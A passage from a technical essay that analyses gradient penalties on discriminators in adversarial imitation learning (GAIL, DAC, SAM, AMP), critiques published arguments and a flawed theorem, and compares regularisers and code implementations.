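The ablation is hard to interpret, partly because they describe it in two ways. In one passage, they say that $\log D$ gave poor results. In another, they compare $-\log(1-D)$ with the sum of the two rewards, which is the logit, and say that $-\log(1-D)$ did far better. The gap was smaller on HalfCheetah, the one task where the agent cannot end an episode early. They expected the smaller gap, which a difference in smoothness would not predict, so the bias from the reward's sign probably explains part of the result. However, they used absorbing states in every experiment, which should have reduced that bias, as it did for Orsini and colleagues.

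The argument also has gaps. The limit $k/D$ is only an upper bound on the slope of $\log D$. At $D=0.01$, that slope reaches 100 only if the logit's slope reaches 101, and a smaller logit slope would give a smaller reward slope.

A small slope early in training can also mean the reward carries little information. Suppose the logit has slope 1 and a policy sample at $D=0.01$ moves one unit towards the expert. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ rises from 0.010 to 0.027, while $\log D$ rises from −4.61 to −3.62.

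Finally, the argument covers the policy's samples and depends on their $D$ staying well below 1. Expert samples can have a $D$ near 1 from the start, and at $D=0.99$ the limit on the slope of $-\log(1-D)$ is $100k$. Elsewhere in their paper, Blondé and colleagues blame peaks in the reward around expert samples for most of the trouble in off-policy training. Limiting the slope of $D$ does least to limit the slope of their chosen reward around those samples.

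### Why a probability cannot keep a slope of 1

When $D$ is a probability, it has to stay between 0 and 1, so in one dimension it cannot keep rising with slope 1 over a gap longer than 1.

Suppose the policy's samples lie between 0 and 1 and the expert's between 6 and 7. $D$ can rise by at most 1 over the five units between them, so its average slope there is at most 0.2. If $D$ never falls, the average of $(D'-1)^2$ over the gap is at least $(1-0.2)^2=0.64$. With $\lambda=10$, that adds at least 6.4 to the loss when the penalty is evaluated at points in the gap. By comparison, a discriminator that has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 everywhere has a cross-entropy loss of only 1.39.

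Even when $D$ cannot reach the two-sided penalty's target slope of 1 across the whole gap, the penalty still favours a steady climb over an abrupt one, as zero-centred interpolation does. Under the one-sided penalty, $D$ can stay flat for four units and climb over the fifth without being penalised. Blondé and colleagues got similar results overall with both forms and concluded that an upper limit on the slope is enough. Pushing smaller slopes up towards 1 was apparently not what made the penalty work on their tasks.

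If $D$ is allowed to fall, it can meet the target gradient norm of 1 by zigzagging with slopes of 1 and −1 (apart from the corners), which would make a poor reward. With several input dimensions, the gradient can also point sideways, across the line between a policy sample and an expert sample. Distances grow with dimension. Two independent states with 376 coordinates, each with variance 1, are typically about 27 units apart, so the net rise in $D$ along the line between them averages less than 0.04 per unit. A gradient with norm 1 would have to come almost entirely from sideways slopes, or from rises that later falls cancel.

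The logit has no ceiling, so it can keep a slope of 1 over any distance. Over the five-unit gap, it could go from −2.5 to 2.5, which takes $D$ from 0.08 to 0.92. (Adversarial motion priors usually use a least-squares score with no sigmoid, which has no ceiling either.)

### Units, normalisation and chosen features

A gradient is a change in output per unit of input, so the effect of limiting its norm depends on the input's units. Suppose the discriminator's only input is a joint angle and the penalty keeps the logit's slope at or below 1. If two postures differ by 0.1 radians, their logits can differ by at most 0.1. In degrees, the same postures are 5.7 units apart, so their logits can differ by up to 5.7. Starting from $h=0$, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ could then rise by up to 0.05 with radians and 5.04 with degrees, with the same robot, data, $\lambda$ and $k$.

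Normalising the observations also changes the units in which the penalty measures slope. If a program divides an input by its standard deviation $\sigma$, a slope limit of 1 on the normalised input is a limit of $1/\sigma$ on the original. For a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians and a joint velocity with one of 5 radians per second, normalising makes the limit ten times looser for the angle and five times tighter for the velocity. Many programs also update $\sigma$ during training. If the angle's standard deviation doubles because the policy explores more widely, the limit per radian halves, even though the penalty's settings are the same.

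Blondé and colleagues normalise states with running statistics for the policy and the value network. Doing the same for the discriminator mostly made performance worse, so they did not normalise its inputs. The reason is unclear from their ablation, because normalisation both changed the units in which the penalty measures slope and made the discriminator's inputs shift as the statistics changed. Either effect could have hurt performance.

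The norm also combines the slopes for all the inputs. If the output depends equally on all 393 numbers in a Humanoid state and action, a total norm of 1 means a slope of about 0.05 for each. When the inputs include actions, larger slopes for the state leave less for the action at a given norm. A discriminator that takes only a single state as input has no slope with respect to the action, so its reward can distinguish two actions in the same state only through the states they lead to.

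Many inputs are features that a researcher has designed, and the penalty then measures distance between features. If the discriminator sees $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$, its slope with respect to the original input is

$$\nabla_x f = J_\phi(x)^\top\,\nabla_\phi f$$

where $J_\phi$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features. A feature that changes quickly with $x$ lets the reward change quickly too, and a difference that the features leave out cannot affect the reward.

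Kostrikov and colleagues represent an absorbing state by setting an added indicator input to 1 and all other inputs to 0. The indicator is 0 in every other state. The value 1 is arbitrary, but it affects what the discriminator can learn under a gradient penalty. If the logit's slope is limited to 1, changing the indicator alone can change the logit by at most 1, and using an indicator value of 10 would raise that limit to 10. Interpolating between an absorbing state and an ordinary one also produces indicator values such as 0.4, so WGAN-GP would apply some of its penalty to states that cannot occur.

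Blondé and colleagues suggest another such feature, the "phase", or how far the episode has progressed, and expect it to make the WGAN-GP penalty more useful. Its effect would depend heavily on how it is encoded. Their episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so encoding the phase as a raw step count instead of a fraction between 0 and 1 would allow it to change the output 1,000 times as much.

### What papers and code differentiate

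Published descriptions do not always specify which function a method penalises. Kostrikov and colleagues write that they update the discriminator with "GAN+GP" and cite the WGAN-GP paper, but they give no formula of their own. Blondé and colleagues give a formula that takes the gradient of $D$ with respect to both state and action.

Two public implementations of GAIL's discriminator make opposite choices. One is in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.gail* names the discriminator's output "d_logits" but passes it to a loss function that expects probabilities. The network therefore has to end in a sigmoid, and the penalty acts on $D$ rather than on the logits. The target gradient norm is 1. The documentation, PyTorch's *GAILLoss*, gives a default weight of 10, but the penalty is off unless the user turns it on.

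The other implementation, from Google Research, has the same target, the same default weight and the same kind of input, a state joined to an action. Its network ends in a linear layer, so the penalty acts on $h$. The code also returns this output as the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's distribution to the replay buffer's, which is what the optimal logit should be.

At $D=0.5$, TorchRL's penalty pulls the logit's slope towards 4, while Google Research's pulls it towards 1. At $D=0.01$, TorchRL's target rises to 101 and Google Research's remains 1. A penalty weight tuned in one program may therefore be a poor choice in the other, even for the same task and data.

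The two programs also compute their penalty points differently. The Google Research code draws one random number for each pair of samples and uses it for every coordinate, so the point lies on the segment between the two samples, as in the original WGAN-GP. TorchRL draws a separate random number for every coordinate, so the point can fall anywhere in the box with the two samples at opposite corners.

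Using a separate random number for each coordinate has a large effect in high dimensions, because the random numbers average out. Suppose two Humanoid samples differ by the same amount in each of their 393 coordinates. Measured along the segment between them, about 95% of TorchRL's points would lie between 47% and 53% of the way across, and the points would be off the segment by about 29% of its length. Points drawn on the segment would cover its whole length evenly. The effect is weaker if a few coordinates account for most of the difference.

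Some papers are also inconsistent about whether $D$ near 1 means "expert". Blondé and colleagues call expert samples positive and interpret $D$ as the probability that a sample came from the expert, but the loss they print pushes $D$ towards 0 on expert samples. Kostrikov and colleagues print an objective that pushes $D$ towards 1 on the policy's samples, but their reward, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, is correct only if $D$ near 1 means "expert". Implementing either set of formulas as printed would reward the policy for behaving unlike the expert. Both groups report policies that perform close to the expert, so the errors are probably in the printed formulas and not in the code.

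The size of the penalty would not reveal such a mistake, because $D$ and $1-D$ have the same gradient norm. However, swapping the labels exchanges the slopes of $-\log(1-D)$ and $\log D$, which reverses the argument about which reward is smooth early in training. The documentation of imitation, a Python library, states explicitly that its convention is the opposite of the GAIL paper's. It defines $D$ as the sigmoid of the reward network's output, with 1 meaning "expert", and derives the reward $-\log(1-D)$ from that definition.

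## Why off-policy imitation came to rely on a gradient penalty

Two research groups adapted adversarial imitation to use replay buffers at about the same time. Both added the WGAN-GP penalty to the discriminator and justified it in only a sentence or two. When one group later compared agents trained with and without the penalty, those without it learned almost nothing. A much larger study then got excellent results on four of the same tasks without the penalty, after tuning the discriminator's learning rate.

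### Replay buffers and a borrowed penalty

According to Kostrikov and colleagues, GAIL can learn most of the standard simulated tasks from 200 expert transitions, drawn from four demonstrations, but it may need up to 25 million steps in the environment. Few physical robots could run for that many steps. Their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), uses a replay buffer and trains the policy with TD3, an off-policy algorithm. Within a million steps, it outperformed GAIL on every task they compared.

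*Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (Blondé and Kalousis, 2019) presents a similar method, SAM, built on DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 refines. On five tasks, from balancing a pendulum to walking on two legs, SAM needed ten to a hundred times fewer environment steps than GAIL. Training generally took more wall-clock time, because SAM makes repeated updates on old experience instead of collecting new experience.

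To compare the expert with the current policy instead of the whole buffer, the discriminator would have to weight each stored sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability in the buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues considered these weights hard to estimate, left them out and found that the algorithm worked well anyway. SAM partly addresses the mismatch by training its discriminator first on the newest batch and then on replayed samples.

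Kostrikov and colleagues added the penalty because an off-policy discriminator can easily overfit. One reason may be that their algorithm updates the discriminator once for every environment step, while GAIL updates it once for each batch of new trajectories. A million-step run with four demonstrations therefore includes a million discriminator updates, all of which take their expert examples from the same 200 or so transitions, so the discriminator has many chances to memorise them. Kostrikov and colleagues report neither a run without the penalty nor the weight they gave it.

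Blondé and Kalousis say the penalty made SAM more stable. They decided against weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step, because Gulrajani and colleagues had seen it make a Wasserstein discriminator diverge. Later results suggest this caution was unnecessary in imitation learning.

### How a peak in the reward reaches the policy

DAC and SAM train a third network, the critic, alongside the policy and the discriminator. The critic $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each later reward counts for less by another factor of $\gamma$, the discount, which is often 0.99. The simplest training target for the critic is

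$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',\mu(s'))$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mu(s')$ is the action that the policy would take there. This is called bootstrapping, because the critic learns partly from its own predictions. (In practice, a slowly updated copy of the critic supplies the second term.) The policy then changes its actions in the direction that raises $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\beta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\Big]$$

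This update uses the critic's slope, which an ordinary policy-gradient update does not. The critic's target includes the reward, so the discriminator's slope affects the policy through the critic.

Blondé and colleagues call the resulting failure an overfitting cascade. The discriminator memorises the expert samples, which creates narrow peaks in the reward. The critic reproduces these peaks, and the policy overfits to them.

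In a made-up example, the action is a single number and the expert's action is 0.5. The reward is 0.1 except between 0.49 and 0.51, where it rises linearly to 4.6 at 0.5 and then falls linearly back to 0.1. If the critic matches this reward exactly, its slope at 0.3 is 0, so a policy acting there gets no gradient to learn from. At 0.495 the slope is 450, and a step size that suits slopes near 1 will move the policy far past the peak. A real critic would probably smooth out the peak, but its errors there would then enter the targets for earlier states.

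On-policy methods usually estimate value from the rewards that actually followed an action. Blondé and colleagues argue that adding up a long run of rewards makes a single peak matter less, while bootstrapping does not. This is partly why their own targets add up several real rewards before bootstrapping. The averaging argument is only partly convincing. A peak of 4.5 among a hundred rewards of 0.7 changes the total by only about 6%, but a fully trained critic estimates the same total, including the peak. A more important difference seems to be that GAIL's policy update never differentiates a critic with respect to the action.

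Errors in the reward also accumulate. If the discriminator overstates the reward by 0.1 at every step, the value is too high by 10 at $\gamma=0.99$. The reward also changes as the discriminator trains, which gives the critic's target a second reason to move. Rescaling the critic's values with running statistics is a common remedy for rewards of varying size. Blondé and Kalousis found one such method, Pop-Art, useful in SAM. In later experiments by Blondé and colleagues, it brought no improvement and did clearly worse on Hopper and Walker2d. They suspect that statistics from outdated rewards slowed the critic down.

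### Runs with and without the penalty

The main ablation used SAM with two refinements from TD3 and the usual ten demonstrations. Each run had a fixed time limit of 12 or 48 hours. Blondé and colleagues used five random seeds with 16 parallel workers each, which they count as 80 seeds. But the workers in a run average their gradients and share one set of weights, so each setting has only five independent runs.

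| Discriminator | Off-policy result |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | Almost no reward |
| Spectral normalisation | Slightly better |
| Spectral normalisation and label smoothing | Much better, but far below the expert |
| Gradient penalty | Close to the expert |
| Gradient penalty and label smoothing | About the same as with the penalty alone |

Label smoothing replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2 to make the discriminator less confident. Runs with and without the gradient penalty differed greatly on every task except the easiest, InvertedDoublePendulum.

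Blondé and colleagues' agents did remarkably badly without the penalty. Kostrikov and colleagues had trained a policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a fixed discriminator that output 0.5 for every input. That policy still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's return, because a constant positive reward rewards the policy for staying upright. A discriminator that learns without a penalty can apparently be worse than one that doesn't learn at all. The comparison is loose, since Kostrikov and colleagues did not use absorbing states in that run and Blondé and colleagues did.

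Blondé and colleagues also tried random expert distillation without a gradient penalty. This method learns a reward from the expert data before policy training starts and never updates it. On every task, the agents learned to stay upright until the time limit but stalled there. So an unpenalised learned reward does not always ruin off-policy training. The near-total failure occurred when the discriminator kept training against the policy.

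The result for spectral normalisation is harder to reconcile with the paper's title, *Lipschitzness Is All You Need*. This method divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. With the usual activation functions, this keeps the slopes of both the logit and $-\log(1-D)$ at or below 1 everywhere, not just at sampled points. If limiting the reward's slope were enough, the runs with spectral normalisation should have succeeded.

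One possible explanation is that spectral normalisation limited the logit's slope too tightly. A gradient penalty on $D$ with a target of 1, by comparison, allows the logit a slope of 4 or more. Under spectral normalisation, each layer also stretches most inputs by much less than the maximum, so the logit may have been too flat to tell good behaviour from bad.

TD3 adds a little noise to the action in the critic's target, which makes the critic give similar values to similar actions. Blondé and colleagues show that, for small noise, this behaves much like a gradient penalty on the critic, though only with respect to the action. All the failed runs in the table used this noise, so smoothing the critic in this way was not enough to make up for an unregularised reward.

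In on-policy training, by contrast, GAIL did not need the penalty to reach its best performance on any of the five tasks in this part of the study. With the penalty, it reached that level sooner on Hopper, Walker2d and, most clearly, Humanoid, but later on Ant and HalfCheetah. Blondé and colleagues take this as support for their view that bootstrapping is the bottleneck. However, the off-policy algorithm also replays old samples and updates the policy using the critic's gradient, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

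### Testing the bound on the value function's slope

Blondé and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why a smooth reward helps. It assumes a deterministic environment, where the next state is $s'=f(s,a)$, and a deterministic policy $a=\mu(s)$. The reward has a slope of at most $\delta$ with respect to the state and action together. If $\gamma^2C<1$, the theorem says that the true value function satisfies

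$$\|\nabla_{s,a}Q\|\le\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2C}},\qquad C=A^2\max(1,B^2)$$

Here $A$ bounds the size of the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to state and action, and $B$ does the same for the derivatives of $\mu$ with respect to the state. Both use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For an episode that ends at step $T$, the bound at step $t$ is

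$$\delta\sqrt{\frac{1-(\gamma^2C)^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^2C}}$$

or $\delta\sqrt{T-t}$ when $\gamma^2C=1$.

A very simple world shows that the theorem is wrong as stated. Let the state be one number that never changes, so $f(s,a)=s$, and let the policy always take the same action. Then $A=1$, $B=0$ and $C=1$, and every assumption holds. If the reward is $\delta s$, the value is

$$Q=\delta s\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\delta s}{1-\gamma}$$

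At $\gamma=0.99$, its slope is $100\delta$. The formula gives a maximum of about $7.1\delta$.

The main error is in the last part of the proof. The gradient of $Q$ is the sum of the terms $\gamma^k g_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient, with respect to the current state and action, of the reward $k$ steps ahead. The proof uses

$$\Big\|\sum_k\gamma^k g_k\Big\|^2\le\sum_k\gamma^{2k}\|g_k\|^2$$

and cites the triangle inequality. But that inequality says that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Squaring the sum produces cross terms, which the proof leaves out. For two gradients that both equal 1, the left side would be $(1+1)^2=4$ and the right side $1^2+1^2=2$. The step is valid if gradients from different times are perpendicular. In the unchanging world, they all point the same way.

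An earlier lemma makes a similar mistake when it adds the effect of the next state on the reward to the effect of the next action. Suppose $f(s,a)=s$, $\mu(s)=s$ and $r=s+a$. Raising the current state by 1 raises the next reward by 2, so the squared slope is 4, but the lemma limits it to 2. Replacing $\max(1,B^2)$ with $1+B^2$ repairs the lemma. With the triangle inequality applied correctly as well, the bound becomes

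$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma A\sqrt{1+B^2}}$$

provided the denominator is positive. This gives $100\delta$ for the unchanging world, which is exactly right.

There is also a more elementary argument. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the map from one state-action pair to the next. Two pairs that start a distance $d$ apart are at most $L^kd$ apart after $k$ steps, so their rewards at that point differ by at most $\delta L^kd$. Adding up the discounted differences gives a slope of at most

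$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma L}\qquad\text{if }\gamma L<1$$

The gap between the two formulas depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. If a one-dimensional state halves at every step, the true slope is about $2.0\delta$ and the published formula gives $1.2\delta$. If it shrinks by only a tenth at every step, the true slope is about $9.2\delta$ and the published formula gives $2.2\delta$.

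Under the corrected bound, halving the limit on the reward's slope still halves the limit on the value function's slope. But the value function can be much steeper than the published formula allows, even when the environment doesn't amplify differences.

The bound soon becomes useless when the dynamics do amplify differences. With $L=1.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it exceeds $10^{18}\delta$ for a 1,000-step episode. A walking robot can easily have such dynamics, since one of two nearly identical states may lead to a fall. Blondé and colleagues recognise this problem and call it compounding variations.

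Their version of the bound is harder to apply because it uses the Frobenius norm. Hopper's state has 11 numbers. Even if the state never changed, its matrix of derivatives would have a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{11}$, so $C$ would be 11 and the condition $\gamma^2C<1$ would fail. The elementary bound uses $L=1$ in the same case. Both bounds also apply to the true value function of a reward whose slope is limited everywhere, while the experiments used an approximate critic and a penalty at sampled points. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that a smooth reward helps, but it doesn't explain why the unpenalised runs failed so completely.

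### Other ways to restrain a discriminator

Orsini and colleagues tested the penalty against six alternatives in their large study.

| Regulariser | How it works |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Limits the slope at sampled points |
| Spectral normalisation | Limits how far each weight matrix can stretch its input |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of samples with blended labels |
| Dropout | Switches off random inputs and hidden units during training |
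| Weight decay | Shrinks the weights at every step |
| Entropy bonus | Favours outputs near 0.5 |
| PUGAIL | Treats policy samples as unlabelled instead of as non-expert |

They varied dozens of settings at random instead of testing each regulariser in one fixed configuration. For each regulariser, they looked at the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what someone could expect after trying 13 random configurations. Spectral normalisation did best overall, with the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay tied only slightly behind.

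Dropout worked best at unusually high rates, removing half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units. The best weight-decay coefficient was 10, far above the values common in supervised learning. The best gradient-penalty weight overall was 1, whereas Gulrajani and colleagues used 10. A target norm of 1 was slightly better on most tasks, but 0 was clearly better for learning to hammer a nail from human demonstrations.

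Performance rose sharply at lower discriminator learning rates when the discriminator was trained with an entropy bonus, with PUGAIL or without a regulariser. The best rate in these cases was $10^{-6}$, between 100 and about 300 times lower than the best rate for the reinforcement-learning algorithm. With the other regularisers, performance was much less sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate.

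Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low learning rate itself regularises the discriminator. Optimisers such as Adam usually change each weight by at most about the learning rate per update. At $10^{-6}$, a weight would need around a million updates in the same direction to change by 1, so the discriminator is unlikely to form sharp peaks around the expert samples.

They then trained 30 seeds with each regulariser, using the best value they had found for each setting and choosing the learning rate and input normalisation separately for each task. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, agents did very well without regularisation, and adding it brought little or no improvement. It helped on harder tasks, including Humanoid and controlling a five-fingered hand, where several regularisers worked about equally well. Regularisation also mattered more with human demonstrations than with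 those from a trained agent, perhaps because a discriminator can more easily overfit to one person's habits.

These results contradict the claim that off-policy imitation needs a gradient penalty. Blondé and colleagues had used a single configuration, and Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on the four tasks above without explicit regularisation. Orsini and colleagues do not list Humanoid among the tasks in the earlier off-policy tests, so the two studies do not directly conflict on harder problems.

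The practical case for a penalty is stronger than this suggests. Orsini and colleagues picked the best learning rate for each task by measuring performance with the true task reward, which people who use imitation learning often don't have. Without it, they can't easily tell which learning rate is working, so a discriminator that does reasonably well over a wide range of learning rates is very useful. A gradient penalty provides that, as do spectral normalisation, dropout and weight decay.

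In a revised version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that the new results complement their own. They point out that the gradient penalty and spectral normalisation, which limit the slope explicitly, are among the top performers, and argue that the other regularisers that perform as well limit the slope indirectly. For example, dropout lowers the Lipschitz constant of each layer, weight decay in the last layer stops the output from changing too quickly, and mixup discourages abrupt changes between samples.

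This is a reasonable account of why dropout and weight decay work, but it does not explain the successful runs that had no regulariser. A low learning rate may well keep the reward smooth too, but the claim becomes hard to test if every way of weakening a discriminator counts as a limit on its slope. Measuring the slope of the reward in those unregularised runs would help.

The two studies also had different results with spectral normalisation, which failed in one and came first in the other, although both kept the norm of each weight matrix at or close to 1. Input scaling may partly explain the difference, since Orsini and colleagues tried several ways of normalising the discriminator's inputs and Blondé and colleagues used none. Differences in learning rate or network size could also be responsible.

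### Deterministic policies as a rival explanation

*Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) attributes exploding gradients to the combination of a deterministic policy and the reward $-\log(1-D)$. Wang, Zhu and colleagues repeated training 11 times on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d with three deterministic algorithms, including DDPG and TD3, and two stochastic ones. On average, more than 36% of the deterministic runs failed, often because the reward was close to zero from the start. The stochastic runs all converged, though about ten times more slowly.

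One of the stochastic methods builds on SAC, an off-policy algorithm whose critic also learns by bootstrapping. That method's success suggests that bootstrapping and replay don't cause failure on their own. In Orsini and colleagues' study, the deterministic algorithms performed about as well as SAC when the other settings were suitable, so a deterministic policy isn't enough to cause failure either.

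Wang and colleagues treat a deterministic policy as a Gaussian policy whose spread shrinks to zero. For one action with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient contains the factor $(a-\mu(s))/\sigma^2$, where $a$ is the expert's action and $\mu(s)$ is the policy's mean action. If the two actions differ by 0.1, the factor is 10 at $\sigma=0.1$ and 1,000 at $\sigma=0.01$. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient can grow without limit whenever the policy's action differs from the expert's.

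One weakness of this argument is that the formula also multiplies the factor by the policy's probability density at the expert's action, which shrinks much faster than the factor grows as $\sigma$ falls. In the same example, the product falls from about 24 at $\sigma=0.1$ to less than $10^{-17}$ at $\sigma=0.01$. DDPG and TD3 also don't use this gradient, because they follow the slope of the critic. The failed runs are better evidence than the theorem. Their rewards were near zero from the start, which is what a discriminator would produce if it were already certain about every policy sample.

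Their remedy, CREDO, clips the reward during training. They also report that switching to AIRL's reward reduces the problem. Clipping limits how high the reward can go but not how steeply it rises. In the earlier example, capping the reward at 1 would leave a slope of 450 on the way up, followed by a flat top. If clipping reliably prevented failures, that would suggest the size of the reward matters more than its slope. Orsini and colleagues got only small gains from clipping, which gives that idea little support.

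## Penalising expert samples in adversarial motion priors

DAC and SAM adopted WGAN-GP, which penalises gradients at interpolated points. Researchers in character animation and legged robotics mostly default to an R1-type penalty, evaluated only at the expert's samples. Their work follows a method called adversarial motion priors. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used this method to make simulated characters perform tasks, such as dribbling a ball to a target, in the style of recorded human or animal movement.

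### From motion clips to a style reward

A motion clip records an actor's poses but not the forces that produced them, so the discriminator cannot judge state-action pairs. It judges pairs of successive states $(s,s')$ instead. Its output supplies a style reward $r^S$, which the program adds to an ordinary task reward $r^G$:

$$r = w^G r^G + w^S r^S$$

Both weights were 0.5 in the task experiments. The task reward can be simple, such as a reward for moving in a given direction at a given speed. The discriminator does not take the goal as input, so the same clips can be used for many tasks. The largest dataset had 56 clips from eight people, totalling 434 seconds, while a zombie walk was learned from a single 18-second clip.

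In each round, the current policy collects about 4,096 transitions. The program computes their style rewards immediately and copies the transitions into a replay buffer that holds 100,000, or about 24 rounds' worth. The discriminator trains on batches of 256 transitions from the clips and 256 from the buffer. The policy trains only on the newest transitions, using PPO, an on-policy algorithm. Peng and colleagues added the buffer to keep the discriminator from overfitting to the latest batch.

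AMP trains its policy with PPO, which does not differentiate a critic with respect to the action. A steep discriminator therefore cannot misdirect policy updates through that gradient, as it can in DAC and SAM. On-policy GAIL also did not need a penalty in tests by Blondé and colleagues, so if AMP needs one, it must be for another reason.

### A least-squares score and a reward with a peak

AMP replaces cross-entropy with a least-squares loss. The discriminator has no sigmoid, and its output $D$ is an unbounded score with a target of 1 for clips and −1 for the policy:

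$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clips}}\big[(D-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[(D+1)^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative at one input to zero gives the optimal score, $(\rho_E-\rho_\beta)/(\rho_E+\rho_\beta)$. This is twice the optimal probability from cross-entropy, minus 1, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The style reward is

$$r^S=\max\big[0,\;1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

| Score $D$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
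| Style reward | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The reward is highest at a score of 1 and falls above it. A score of 2 earns the same reward as a score of 0, which the optimal discriminator gives when it cannot tell the two sources apart. The optimal score never exceeds 1, so anything higher comes from approximation error or extrapolation. Because the reward falls above 1, a policy cannot gain by pushing the score higher, as it could if the reward were a logit. Peng and colleagues give a more modest reason for the formula: it keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

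The reward falls to 0 at a score of −1, which is the score the discriminator is trained to give every policy sample. If that training succeeds, the policy earns almost no reward whatever it does, and samples that score below −1 earn exactly 0. Peng and colleagues chose the least-squares loss because a saturated sigmoid can leave a generator without useful gradients, but it does not remove the cliff described earlier, since a function with one plateau at 1 and another at −1 minimises it perfectly.

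The style reward is also never negative, so it favours long episodes just as $-\log(1-D)$ does. In most tasks, an episode ends early if anything but the feet touches the ground. This may be partly why the character failed to learn the front flip and instead learned to shuffle forwards without falling.

### The penalty at clip samples

The discriminator's full loss adds a third term:

$$\frac{w^{\text{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clips}}\Big[\big\|\nabla_\phi D(\phi)\big\|^2\Big],\qquad \phi=(\Phi(s),\Phi(s'))$$

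The target norm is 0 and the weight $w^{\text{gp}}$ is 10, so the squared gradient norm has a coefficient of 5. The gradient is taken with respect to the features $\Phi$ that the discriminator receives, rather than the full state. The features are the velocity and spin of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet, all relative to the character's body.

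A coefficient of 5 is large for this loss. The classification loss is 2 for a discriminator that outputs 0 everywhere and 0 for a perfect one. A gradient norm of 0.63 at the clip samples adds a penalty of about 2, which is as large as the difference between those two losses.

A made-up example shows how this can help the policy. One clip sample lies at $m$ on a line, one policy sample lies at $-m$, and the discriminator is $D(x)=bx$. The total loss is $2(bm-1)^2+5b^2$, which is smallest when $b=2m/(2m^2+5)$.

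| Distance between samples | Policy's reward, no penalty | Policy's reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.75 |

Without the penalty, the discriminator scores expert samples at 1 and policy samples at −1 however far apart they are, so the policy gains nothing by getting closer to the clip. The penalty makes the reward rise as the policy approaches the clip.

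The result depends on the discriminator being linear, so that its slope is the same at both samples. A more flexible network could change its output sharply between them, incurring no penalty and giving the policy no reward. AMP's networks lie between these extremes. Their rectified linear units make the output piecewise linear, so a gradient of 0 at a clip sample holds throughout the linear piece around it. The size of these pieces and how quickly the output changes beyond them depend on the network and its training.

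The penalty may also explain why AMP's discriminator needed joint velocities as separate inputs for some motions, even though they can be computed from two successive poses. Without these inputs, a character that should have been rolling tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. At 30 steps per second, increasing a joint's velocity by 3 radians per second changes the second pose by only 0.1 radians. If the score's slope is 0.5 per unit of input, this change in pose can move the score by only 0.05, while the change in a separate velocity input can move it by 1.5. Because the penalty discourages steep slopes near the clips, it would make it harder for the discriminator to extract velocity from small differences in pose. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and rescaling the inputs would change the numbers.

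### The evidence from AMP's ablation

Peng and colleagues tested the penalty on single-clip imitation, where the character copies one short motion and the style reward is the only reward. Without the penalty, performance tended to fluctuate widely during training and the final motions had noticeable visual artefacts. The penalty also sped up learning substantially on many skills. They call it the most vital component of the system.

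That ranking covers only two components, since the learning curves compare the full method with one version that lacks the penalty and another that lacks velocity features. The paper reports no runs without the replay buffer or with cross-entropy in place of least squares. It supports the penalty with curves and video but gives no table of final errors for the unpenalised runs.

A table compares the full method's errors, averaged over three random seeds, with those of motion tracking, an older approach that uses a hand-designed reward for matching a reference pose at each moment. Tracking had the lower average error on 18 of 20 motions, and AMP did better on the spin and the side flip. For walking, joints were out of place by an average of 1.8 centimetres with tracking and 3.0 with AMP. For the back flip, the errors were 7.6 and 15.0 centimetres. These are good results for a method that is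 not given the frame to copy at each moment, and they show that the penalised discriminator can supply a usable reward.

The ablation also used very little expert data. A back flip lasts 1.75 seconds, or about 50 transitions at 30 per second, so a batch of 256 includes each transition about five times. This gives the discriminator ample opportunity to memorise them. The largest dataset has about 250 times as much motion and is usually used with a task reward, so the penalty may matter less in that setting, or for different reasons.

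The ablation compares a penalty at clip samples with no penalty. It has no runs with the penalty at policy samples, at both kinds of sample, or on segments between them. It is good evidence that AMP's discriminator needs regularisation when it learns from one short clip, but it cannot show that clip samples are the right place to apply the penalty.

### Overshooting without a gradient

Peng and colleagues justify the penalty with the theory behind R1, in which a nonzero gradient at the real data makes the generator overshoot and oscillate. They also cite the WGAN-GP and DRAGAN papers for this technique, but only R1 matches the penalty they describe.

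The policy in AMP never receives that gradient, so the explanation cannot apply as written.

A weaker version of this account can still hold. Suppose the policy already moves much like the clips, but the score still rises with, say, stride length. The policy's random variation produces some longer strides, which earn more reward, so PPO makes them more common. The discriminator then learns that long strides come from the policy and lowers their score, and the policy shortens its stride again. The Dirac-GAN oscillates in the same way, except that its generator follows a gradient instead of using trial and error. Flattening the score at the clips removes the initial incentive to lengthen the stride. This account would predict the large fluctuations in the unpenalised runs.

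AMP's reward changes the strength of the effect. Where the reward is above 0, its slope is

$$\nabla r^S=\tfrac12(1-D)\,\nabla D$$

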